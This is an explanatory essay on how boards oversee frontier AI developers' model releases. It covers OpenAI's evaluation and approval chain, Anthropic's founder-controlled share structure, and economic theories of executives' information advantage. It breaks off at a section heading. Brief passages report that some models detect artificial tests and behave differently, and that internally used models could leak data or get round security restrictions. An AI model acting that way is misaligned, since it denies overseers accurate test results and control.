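# Board oversight of AI developers' model releases and the information advantage of executives

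## How a model release is decided and what a board is

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. For each new model, the developer must decide whether to make it available outside the company, to whom, and with which safeguards. Executives make this release decision, and the board of directors, which oversees them, can question it and, if necessary, overrule it.

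Directors learn about a model late, and mostly from documents that other people wrote, while executives work alongside the teams that trained and tested it. This raises the question of whether directors can check a release decision at all. Economists and lawyers argued over the same question for other kinds of company long before anyone asked it about AI.

### From the finished training run to the release

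Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, lists twelve developers with such a policy. The earliest policy dates from September 2023. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs new protections), and nine include conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

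OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in enough detail to follow a single model through them. The text may change, since *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026. The framework covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the speeding up of AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

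The process starts when technical staff run the trained model through a set of automated evaluations. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that signals that the model may have crossed a threshold. The evaluations use substitute tasks. The biological ones, for example, cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work, because nobody builds a weapon to see whether the model can help. The staff then compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to read them. Information is first lost at this step, because the report leaves out the full record of what the model did in every attempt. It contains only a table and some remarks, which the people who ran the tests choose.

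It also matters who runs the evaluations and writes the reports. Under OpenAI's original 2023 framework, a dedicated Preparedness team did both, according to passages quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI has since dissolved that team and given its duties to other groups, according to an automatically generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A director who had learned over several releases how far to trust the team's reports would have to learn this again for the new authors.

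The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean human experts probing the model or a laboratory study by outside evaluators. OpenAI calls the determination a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't settle it. Such a judgment is harder to pass on than a number. If the members disagree, the chair makes the final call, so a divided group can still produce a single recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, which may preserve a record of the disagreement, but people further up have to read that record to learn of it.

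If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The evidence might be how much effort hired attackers needed to bypass the model's refusals, or how fast the monitoring staff catch abuse. OpenAI expects that most releases will reuse safeguards from earlier ones and need little new stress-testing. That is sensible engineering, but some of the evidence behind a new release may come from an older and weaker model, and a summary can easily omit this. The advisory group reads this report too, and then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower conditions.

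The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. At this step, Leadership also weighs considerations that no safety report contains, such as a rival's launch date or a promise to a large customer. The executive who makes the decision knows how close it was, but people who hear about it later may learn only the outcome.

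Last, the board may review the decision. Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports and information from Leadership. The board can reverse a decision. The committee can therefore review a decision at any time, but the framework does not require a review before every release. Under the 2023 version, the advisory group was to send its reports to Leadership and the board at the same time. The committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised the committee regular reports on later models and the full board periodic briefings.

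A briefing can also become outdated. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded that Astra did reach that level, and announced this on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra*. A director who had heard only the earlier assessment would have had a wrong idea of the model, even though the assessment accurately described the evidence at the time.

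### What a board does

A board of directors is a small group of people, often around ten, who hold final legal authority over a company. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or issuing new shares. It leaves running the company to the executives, and mostly approves what others propose and monitors how they carry it out. The theory of the firm calls this role decision control.

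Many directors are outside directors, who are not executives or employees of the company, and most of them have other jobs. A full board meets perhaps once a quarter, with extra meetings in a crisis, and management usually prepares the papers. Because ten part-time people cannot examine everything in depth, boards set up committees. A committee is a handful of directors who take on one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay, meet more often than the full board and report back to it. Some committees only advise, but the board gives others the power to decide.

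An organization's legal form determines whom its directors serve. In an ordinary company, such as Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, the shareholders elect the directors, who owe duties to the company and its shareholders. The shareholders are entitled to what is left after the company has met its obligations. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend its money on its stated purpose. Its directors commonly choose their own successors, and it is usually a state attorney general, not an investor, who can take them to court over the mission. A nonprofit can still own or control a business, and is then called that business's nonprofit parent.

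A public benefit corporation sits between the two. It has shareholders and can pay them profits, but its charter names a public benefit. In Delaware, where many American companies register, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. This gives directors room to turn down profitable releases, but by default the shareholders still elect them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the SSC belongs to the Foundation's board.

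### A test score and what lies behind it

None of these legal forms gives a director any knowledge of the model, and the material the board receives may be incomplete. For example, an ordinary slide might read, "Cyber tests: 41%. Threshold: 50%. Not crossed."

The engineer who ran the tests knows how the figure was calculated. The model solved 41 of 100 tasks. It refused to attempt 12, because the team had tested a version with its safety training in place, and the test software crashed on another 8. All 20 were counted as failures. Without them, the model solved 41 of 80, or 51 per cent, which is above the threshold. The engineer also knows that the scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and keep notes, was an old one, and that the model did better with a colleague's newer scaffold on the few tasks they had time to try.

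Nothing on the slide is false. OpenAI has rules against most of these faults. Its testers are supposed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the highest settings and the best scaffold available. But somebody has to know whether the testers managed this time and, if they didn't, how much it matters. The engineer could add footnotes, but there might be forty of them, and knowing which three could change the decision takes much of the expertise needed to write them.

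Knowledge of this sort is specific knowledge, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on because explaining it takes time and the listener would need training. Some of it may be impossible to write down, such as an engineer's sense that another week of work on the scaffold would have raised the score a lot.

The information advantage is what executives know about a decision that the directors checking it do not. It overlaps only partly with specific knowledge. A chief executive may never have heard about the 8 crashed tasks, but is there every day, can walk over and ask, and has a large say in what goes into the board's papers. Some of the advantage is quite easy to put into words, such as the rival's launch date or a senior researcher's objection. Directors may lack that kind of information only because nobody told them, and a direct question would bring it out. Specific knowledge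 is harder for directors to get because they may not know what to ask.

A slide gives a board much less information than OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside evaluators. The agreement lets them work with some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list: saved copies of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the engineers responsible.

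Even the engineers' knowledge has limits. Some models detect signs that they are in an artificial test and behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in an article that the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна summarised in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. Partly for reasons like these, OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. A cautious rule like this helps directors because they can ask whether the company applied it without having to understand each test themselves. They still need someone who knows the tests to judge how large the safety margin should be.

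### Use inside the company before release

The risk from a model often begins before its release, with internal use. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it, and it can go on for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and by then its own staff were using the model for programming and customer support.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. A company short of AI researchers would gain a great deal from using a model that can do AI research. Stix and colleagues concede that outsiders know very little about how developers use their models internally, so their argument rests more on incentives than on observation.

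OpenAI has since described part of its practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in a sealed environment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that once the model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk. A model with this access could leak data or get round security restrictions before any customer has used it.

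The written rules cover this stage unevenly. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to significant agents (models that act on their own over many steps) that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, applies only "in some cases" to internal use. Other decisions come earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Decisions after release include whether to let customers retrain the model and whether to publish its weights, the numbers that make it up, which the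 company cannot take back once they are public.

By the time a board reviews a model for release, the company may already depend on it. Refusing the release keeps the model from the public, but unless the directors also ask about internal use, it leaves the model running inside the company with whatever access the staff have given it.

### Four views of the board's position

Writers on boards disagree about how much the executives' information advantage matters. Some hold that it is enough to separate those who propose and carry out a decision from those who approve and monitor it, because a director can refuse a badly supported proposal without knowing everything the executives know. Others reply that whoever has the information in effect makes the decision, so directors without specific knowledge have only formal power. A third group thinks the missing knowledge can reach the board if someone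 is assigned to bring it, such as an internal auditor or an outside evaluator with access to the company's systems. A fourth group thinks bargaining power matters more than knowledge, since even a fully informed board will lose to a chief executive whom the investors and staff would follow elsewhere.

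## The view that boards can control decisions they do not manage

The best-known argument that a board can check decisions it did not make is about forty years older than the first safety framework. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) set out to explain why most large companies outside finance leave important decisions to managers who usually own little of the company. Most of the loss from a bad decision therefore falls on other people, as it also does in universities, charities and big law firms. The arrangement's success was puzzling because writers since Adam Smith had worried that such managers would be careless or enrich themselves.

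They answer that these organizations survive because they divide each decision between different people. Unless a government decrees otherwise, the kind of organization that lasts is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. So if very different organizations that have lasted all divide their decisions in the same way, the division probably solves a problem they share.

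### Four steps, and who bears the risk

Fama and Jensen break a decision into four steps: initiation (drawing up a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring how well people performed and rewarding them for it). The same people usually initiate and implement, so they group those steps as decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control. Since monitoring includes the rewards, a board that reads reports about a launch but has no say over anyone's pay or job does only part of the monitoring.

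Separation, in their sense, requires only that no individual have exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. Someone can still manage one decision and control another. For example, a head of research might propose a training run to the chief executive and also approve a team leader's proposal.

Whether an organization needs this separation depends on who bears the risk. Employees, lenders and suppliers have contracts that promise them a fixed sum, or a sum tied to some particular measure. The residual claimants get whatever remains, and they bear the risk that it is little. In a company these are the shareholders. The paper links risk to decisions with two hypotheses:

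- Where the people who manage decisions do not bear the residual risk, the organization will separate decision management from decision control.
- Where a few people both manage and control decisions, those few will hold most of the residual claims.

A restaurant owner can pick the menu, approve her own spending and judge the results without a board, because any money she wastes is her own. The chief executive of a listed company who owns 1 per cent of the shares bears only 1 per cent of the loss, so someone else should approve her plans.

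### Where the knowledge is

The choice between these two arrangements also depends on specific knowledge, which is detailed and hard to pass on. Fama and Jensen call an organization noncomplex if one person or a few people hold the specific knowledge that matters for its decisions. Anyone else given the power to approve decisions would know much less, so it is more efficient to let those few both manage and control. Restricting the residual claims to them protects everyone else, but the organization must then choose its decision makers partly for their wealth and their willingness to risk it, and people with most of their money in one business tend to turn down worthwhile but risky projects.

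In a complex organization, people at every level hold pieces of the relevant knowledge. Larger organizations are usually more complex, but the paper gives two exceptions. A research university is complex even if it is small, while a mutual fund can hold enormous assets although only a few people need to know about its investments. In a complex organization, the people with the knowledge should propose and carry out decisions, and others should approve and monitor them.

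A frontier AI developer is complex by this definition, because its engineers, researchers and executives each know different things about the same model.

Fama and Jensen write that insiders throughout a complex organization also hold much of the knowledge needed for control. They therefore expect ratification and monitoring at every level, with each layer checking the one below and the board checking the top managers and the largest decisions. OpenAI's chain from test staff to Safety Advisory Group to Leadership to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) roughly follows this structure. On this account, someone two levels below the board, rather than a director, has to recognize an outdated scaffold, and that person's career should not depend on the launch.

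### Why outside directors would do the job

A director might not bother to use the right to refuse. Fama and Jensen assume that the company pays outside directors little, but they give several reasons to expect these directors to make an effort anyway.

Reputation gives outside directors one reason to control decisions well. Most are senior managers of other organizations, and their future earnings depend mainly on how well people think they do that work. A board seat lets them show that they understand decision control. If the company's controls fail badly enough for an outsider to take it over, their standing suffers, and they can lose much more than their fees. This is plausible, but it assumes that the people who hire directors want firm ones. A chief executive filling a seat may prefer someone known for being agreeable.

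The board's power to dismiss the top managers also supports this view. Because several directors hold that power together, a manager would have to win over a group to escape it.

The board gets its information from rival insiders. People who work together learn about each other's performance with almost no effort, and they compete for the same promotions. Fama and Jensen call this mutual monitoring and want boards to use it. They expect several top managers to sit on the board and report on their own and each other's proposals, and they expect the board to ask more junior managers about the top ones. To protect these informants, a chief executive should not be able to dismiss another top manager without the board's consent. Outside directors then act as arbiters when the insiders disagree. This is the most useful part of the theory for an AI developer's board, because two executives who disagree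 about a model can reveal a problem that no outside director would have found alone, though it fails if the executives settle their differences before the meeting.

The last support comes from outside the company. A falling share price shows that investors expect worse results, and a buyer who blames the managers can purchase enough shares, or win enough shareholders' votes, to replace them and the board. The paper describes takeovers as a "court of last resort". It explains that insiders can safely be the most influential members of a company's board, and can even nominate the outside directors, because somebody can buy the company if they abuse that influence.

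Fama and Jensen acknowledge that a single executive seems to dominate some companies. They think this usually reflects skill at working with the system of checks, and they predict that a company whose chief executive has escaped those checks will lose out to competitors. They add that newspapers regularly report the removal of apparently dominant executives. They don't count how often such removals happen, or how often a board should have acted and did not.

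The rest of their evidence has a similar limit. It shows that many kinds of organization have boards and layers of approval, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. State law in the United States generally requires a corporation to have a board, so having one doesn't prove that the board does useful work. The argument from survival also assumes that badly run organizations have had time to fail. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and no developer has been making frontier releases long enough for competition to have separated good release procedures from bad ones.

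### What replaces the takeover in a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no residual claimants, and nobody can take it over by buying shares. In *Agency Problems and Residual Claims*, a companion paper from the same year, Fama and Jensen argue that nonprofits dominate activities that depend on donations because donors would be reluctant to give to an organization whose owners could pocket the money. Managers could still misuse donations, so Fama and Jensen expect nonprofits to separate management from control as well. They expect this even in a small theatre company where the artistic director has all the relevant knowledge, although it would otherwise be more efficient for the director to both manage and control decisions.

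No outsider can remove a nonprofit's board, so it would be dangerous to fill it with managers and their nominees. Nonprofit boards therefore have few or no voting insiders, and existing members often choose new members. Members are usually substantial donors who serve without pay, and their continuing gifts of money or time signal to other donors that they take the job seriously. The paper identifies one donor-funded exception, the Roman Catholic Church, where parish councils only advise. It suggests that the clergy's vows and lifetime contracts partly substitute for such a board.

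The university is the most instructive case for AI, because its trustees are seldom experts in what they oversee. They can't judge a proposed professor of chemistry themselves. According to Fama and Jensen, they rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees and on reviews by scholars at other universities. Deans and presidents serve fixed terms and are formally evaluated when those terms end, even if no one has complained. Universities write these procedures into their charters or by-laws in more detail than companies do, partly to help trustees who lack specialized knowledge. A board of non-specialists can therefore exercise some control, but only if it is entitled to the reports and evaluations and doesn't depend on the president to decide each time whether to send them.

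### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Nine years later, Jensen returned to the cost of passing on knowledge in a paper with William Meckling, *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992). The paper starts from the idea that decisions go better when the person making them has the relevant knowledge. To arrange this, an organization can either move the knowledge to whoever holds the right to decide or move the right to whoever holds the knowledge.

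Transferring knowledge takes more work than sending a document. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, and they observe that buying a physics textbook doesn't teach anyone physics. This work is easy to underestimate after a decision has gone wrong, because people can often point to a single fact that would have prevented it and would have taken a minute to explain. Nobody knew beforehand that this fact mattered, so to be sure of including it, someone would have had to pass on a large body of material, most of it useless. The engineer with forty possible footnotes to a board slide likewise can't know beforehand which one the board will need.

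Giving the right to decide to the people with the knowledge creates a different problem, because they have aims of their own. Markets largely solve this problem, since someone who knows how to make better use of a machine can buy it and then gain or lose according to how well they use it. A company can't sell an engineer the right to release a model and let her keep the proceeds, so it needs internal rules for assigning decisions, measuring the performance of those who make them, and rewarding or punishing them accordingly.

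Jensen and Meckling draw the trade-off as a graph, in which *d* is the number of levels of hierarchy between the chief executive's office and the decision. The cost of poor information, *I(d)*, falls as the decision moves down towards the people with the knowledge. The cost of inconsistent objectives, *A(d)*, rises at an increasing rate. The best level for the decision is the one that minimizes the total, *I(d) + A(d)*. At that level, one more step down would reduce the cost of poor information by as much as it raised the cost of inconsistent objectives. Both costs are normally still above zero there, so even a well-designed organization makes some decisions badly because the decider knew too little, and others because the decider's objectives differed from the organization's.

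This might apply to a release as follows, using invented numbers and adding the board above the chief executive. Suppose the loss from poor information would be 10 if the board decided, 6 if the chief executive did, 2 for an internal safety group and 1 for the test team. Suppose the loss from conflicting aims would be 0, 1, 4 and 9 respectively. The total losses are 10, 7, 6 and 10, so the safety group should decide, though the chief executive would be nearly as good a choice.

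These numbers depend on an assumption that a board can't safely make. Jensen and Meckling measure conflict against the chief executive's aims and set it at zero for the chief executive, which treats those aims as the organization's own. That is reasonable in a paper about how a chief executive should delegate. But a chief executive who badly wants to launch before a rival may be further from the organization's stated purpose than the safety staff are. If conflict at the chief executive's level costs 6 instead of 1, the total rises to 12, and the chief executive becomes the worst of the four choices.

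The steps of a decision can be assigned to different people. Jensen and Meckling note that the same trade-off applies separately to management rights and control rights. Staff close to the model can propose and carry out a release, while people with less knowledge and fewer conflicts approve and monitor it. Directors need enough knowledge to judge a proposal, which is less than they would need to write one. That may still be a lot, and later economists built models in which an uninformed director does best to approve whatever management proposes.

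A fixed rule further reduces how much the board needs to know. For instance, a board could forbid the release of any model that has crossed a threshold and lacks a tested safeguard. Jensen and Meckling call such rules the most primitive form of control, because a rule written in advance excludes some good choices along with the bad ones. They think these rules work well when the forbidden act is almost never in the organization's interest, as with theft. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards may be a similar case. But most release decisions are about how good the safeguards have to be, and a simple ban is much less useful for those.

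### An imaginary release

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and gives each of the four steps to a different person or group.

The head of product initiates the decision by proposing to open Heron to all customers on 1 June, with a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks. The board's safety committee, which ratifies decisions, hears from the head of testing, who doesn't work for the head of product, that the filter is new and that nobody has tried it on real traffic. The committee approves a smaller release, to 2,000 vetted users, and will allow a general release once the filter catches at least 90 per cent of planted attack requests. The head of deployment implements the smaller release. The head of internal audit monitors it, and the committee appoints him and sets his pay. In the second week he submits 50 planted requests. The filter catches 38 (76 per cent),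 so the committee keeps the release small.

This can succeed even if nobody on the committee understands how the filter works. The members need to hear one objection from someone other than the proposer, turn it into a condition they can state plainly, and have someone with no stake in the launch check it.

Now suppose the chief executive controls initiation, implementation and monitoring, and the committee only ratifies. The chief executive's office prepares the papers, and the head of testing's objection appears as half a line under "residual risks". Suppose the committee is alert and imposes the same two conditions anyway. During implementation, the sales team counts each corporate customer as a single user, so 2,000 users amount to 60,000 people. The chief executive's staff also run the filter test. Of the 50 planted requests, 10 are in languages other than English, and the filter catches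 only 2 of those. The staff decide that other languages are a separate project and exclude them. The filter caught 36 of the remaining 40, or 90 per cent, so the condition is met and Heron opens to everyone.

The committee has kept its power to refuse throughout, and has used it. Fama and Jensen themselves expect the same people to initiate and implement decisions, so it is ordinary for a chief executive to do both. Most of the harm comes from having the chief executive monitor as well, because the person who made the promise then reports on whether it was kept. This also affects the next release. When the chief executive proposes another model, the directors will look at how earlier proposals turned out, and the chief executive's own reports will show that the conditions were met on time.

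A chief executive can also initiate, ratify and implement the same release. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release. If that executive also pushed for the launch and the staff who carry it out report to them, the executive performs all three functions. The board can then only monitor the release and reverse the decision. This can work when customers reach the model through the company's own servers, but not when the company has published the weights.

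### The theory's supports under founder control

Anthropic is an example of a developer whose founders keep control. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus to list its shares on Nasdaq. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, of which only one is for sale. The seven co-founders, acting through a company called Founder LLC, will hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board.

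These rules make a hostile takeover close to impossible. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning that the structure could hinder unwanted mergers, offers to buy out the shareholders and attempts to remove directors. Insiders meanwhile keep the kind of influence that the threat of a takeover was supposed to make safe. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts companies in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic is exempt because the trust has that power.

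The trust could do some of what a takeover does, since it can replace directors without buying anything. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the trust has power over the board for now only as long as the people the board is meant to check allow it.

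A listing will also give Anthropic a public share price. The price will reflect what investors expect the company to earn, but not most harm to people outside the company. The price might well fall when the board holds back a model for good reasons. An investor who thinks the board is doing badly can sell their shares, but can't gather enough votes to change the board.

The founders bear considerable residual risk. Financial Express lists nearly equal holdings for all seven, between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares each, so a disastrous release would cost each of them a lot of money. That partly fits the second hypothesis. But outside investors bear the risk too, and UA.News reports that the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. A founder could therefore sell most of those shares and keep the vote, whereas in the owner-run businesses that Fama and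 Jensen describe, the people who make the decisions also bear the risk of loss.

Reputation is the strongest remaining support for this view. The Standard lists Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. The lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Like the directors Fama and Jensen had in mind, they have established careers elsewhere and reputations to protect. In the original theory, however, a takeover exposes a failing board. Without one, the public might learn of a failure only from an accident or a leak.

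The seven founders might also monitor each other. They have equal votes and similar stakes, somewhat like partners in a law firm, and Fama and Jensen expect partners with similar skills and shared liability to monitor one another closely. They think family ties also help, and the president and the chief executive are sister and brother. But partners and relatives monitor each other to protect their own money, which gives them no reason to tell an outside director what they find.

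### The theory's supports under a nonprofit

At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation controls the business, so no takeover can remove the Foundation's directors. Nonprofits usually make up for the lack of a takeover threat with a board of outsiders who give their own money, but this fits OpenAI poorly. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, distinguish charities funded by donations from nonprofits funded by business income, earned either directly or through a company they control. An AI developer of the second kind gets its money from customers and investors, so its directors don't need to be donors, and there is no large group of other donors watching whether directors take the job seriously. Hwang and Lund add that state attorneys general generally lack the resources and the incentive to watch nonprofits closely.

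The business underneath still has shareholders who want a return. OpenAI's executives therefore face much the same pressure for profit as they would in an ordinary company, but the shareholders can't remove the board that is supposed to check the executives. When it comes to information, the directors are in much the same position as university trustees, and would need something like the faculty reports and outside reviews that trustees get. However, the reports that the SSC can require come from Leadership.

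Hwang and Lund nevertheless argue that an organization can do without shareholder control if it has a real purpose. A clear purpose gives managers a goal, motivates staff, and provides a standard to which employees and others can hold managers. It works only if people believe in it, which is easier when the organization visibly gives up profit. They extend the argument to companies like Anthropic that combine a stated public benefit with limits on shareholders' votes. They cite Denmark as evidence that such organizations can thrive, since companies controlled by foundations account for more than 70 per cent of the value of its stock market.

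This is a serious reply to the claim that only shareholders can keep managers honest, and staff at an AI developer who believe in the mission may well object when a launch seems to betray it. But the Danish figures measure commercial success, and the best-known companies in the paper sell beer, furniture and chocolate. A foundation that owns a brewery can read the accounts and check the product directly. OpenAI's directors may share the mission completely and still have no way of telling from their board papers that the testers left out the requests the filter missed.

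## The view that directors without specific knowledge have power only on paper

OpenAI's nonprofit board has the right to reverse a release, but its members will only use that right if they see a reason to, and the executives are mostly the ones who would know of one. Several economists have built mathematical models in which directors in this position approve almost everything, even though they are diligent and owe the chief executive no favours. They approve because they know so little that any other choice would have a worse expected result.

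This view takes its terms from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy they don't own. The relationship between a board and management is one of those they set out to explain.

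### Why an uninformed board approves

Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Heron could release it in several ways, with different customers, dates and safeguards. The plans look alike to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick a plan at random. The board and the executive each investigate and learn either everything about the plans or nothing. The board learns everything with probability *E*, and the executive with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by spending more time and effort.

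If the board learns the facts, it chooses the plan it likes best, which is worth *B* to it. If only the executive learns them, the executive proposes their own favourite plan, which gives the board, on average, a fraction *α* of *B*. Aghion and Tirole call *α* congruence because it measures how closely the two sides' interests agree. If neither side learns anything, there is no release and both get zero.

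An uninformed board that receives a proposal has three options. Rejecting it yields zero, choosing a different plan blindly risks a disaster, and approving it yields *αB* on average, which is more than zero. The board therefore approves, so the executive has real authority even though the board has formal authority.

The board's expected payoff is:

*EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)*

The first term covers the cases in which the board knows the facts and chooses for itself. The second covers those in which only the executive knows them and the board approves the proposal. *C(E)* is the cost of the board's own investigation. The executive's payoff has the same form, where *b* is the value to the executive of their own favourite plan, *β* is the fraction of it they get from the board's favourite, and *c(e)* is the cost of their investigation:

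*Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)*

Each side keeps investigating until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two conditions, in which *C′(E)* and *c′(e)* are the costs of that little bit more:

- For the board, *(1 − αe)B = C′(E)*.
- For the executive, *(1 − E)b = c′(e)*.

The board investigates less if it trusts the executive's aims or expects the executive to know the facts anyway. The executive investigates less if the board is likely to know the facts and make the decision itself.

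### When cheaper checking makes the board worse off

In a numerical example, both favourite plans are worth 1 and both congruence figures are 0.5. Learning the facts lowers the executive's utility by *e*²/2 and the board's by *kE*²/2, where a higher *k* means that directors find this harder. The two conditions become 1 − 0.5*e* = *kE* and 1 − *E* = *e*, which together give *E* = 0.5/(*k* − 0.5).

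If *k* is 4, the board learns the facts one time in seven. The executive's proposal prevails whenever the executive knows the facts and the board doesn't, which happens 73 per cent of the time (6/7 × 6/7). Now suppose better briefings halve the directors' costs, so *k* falls to 2.

| | *k* = 4 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Board learns the facts and chooses | 14% | 33% |
| Executive's proposal prevails | 73% | 44% |
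| Neither side learns the facts, so no release | 12% | 22% |
| Board's payoff after the cost of its effort | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Executive's payoff after the cost of their effort | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The board has gained a lot of real authority, but its payoff has fallen because the executive investigates less. An executive who expects the board to choose for itself more often has less to gain from finding a good plan, so *e* drops from 0.86 to 0.67. If the executive had kept investigating as hard as before, the cheaper briefings would have raised the board's payoff to 0.51.

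The executive is also worse off, so would rather the directors didn't get the briefings. Aghion and Tirole show that an executive helps the board to learn only if *β* is greater than *e*, meaning that the executive expects more from an informed board's choice than from proposing their own plan. In this example *β* is 0.5, well below *e* in both columns.

A board does not do best by knowing nothing. Its payoff is lowest when *k* is 1.5 and it learns the facts half the time. When *k* is 1, the board always learns them and its payoff is back up to 0.5, and when *k* is 0.5 the payoff is 0.75. But by then the executive has stopped investigating and the directors do all of it, which is hard to imagine at a company that trains frontier models.

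In this model, the executive's effort uncovers plans worth carrying out, so when the executive works less, the company misses some good releases. A board that worries mainly about dangerous releases might accept that, but it would be more worried if the lost effort included safety testing.

Aghion and Tirole also distinguish their model from models of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. In those models, more checking unambiguously improves behavior. A board that checks whether anyone tested an AI model's safeguards is closer to the monitoring case, because skipping the test is plainly wrong. A board that decides whether the safeguards are good enough is closer to Aghion and Tirole's case. Strict checking of clear rules may therefore be safer than frequent interference in matters of judgment.

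### Late papers and short deadlines

Directors have even less real authority when they are in a hurry. In another version of the model, the board starts investigating only after the proposal arrives, and the product earns nothing while it waits. Suppose the directors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the facts in any week and congruence is again 0.5. Each week of delay loses the board half of its best plan's weekly value, but gives it a 10 per cent chance of switching to that plan and gaining the other half for every week the product has left. With 10 weeks left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.5, which equals the loss. If a newer AI model will replace Heron within 10 weeks, the directors should approve the proposal without investigating.

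This calculation counts only lost earnings as the cost of a mistake, so it can't justify approving a model that might hurt people. But it explains why a sensible board can approve releases faster and faster as the gap between models shrinks. Aghion and Tirole add that directors who get involved only when the documents reach them usually have to approve a company's annual report. A safety committee that first hears about a model from the finished Capabilities Report is in much the same position.

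The board can also let a release go ahead and reverse it later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. If reversing costs 3, the board will do it when a bad plan loses 5 but not when it loses 1. The executive keeps real authority over any plan that loses less than 3, and over any plan where the board never finds out how large the loss is.

### What a biased executive can tell the board

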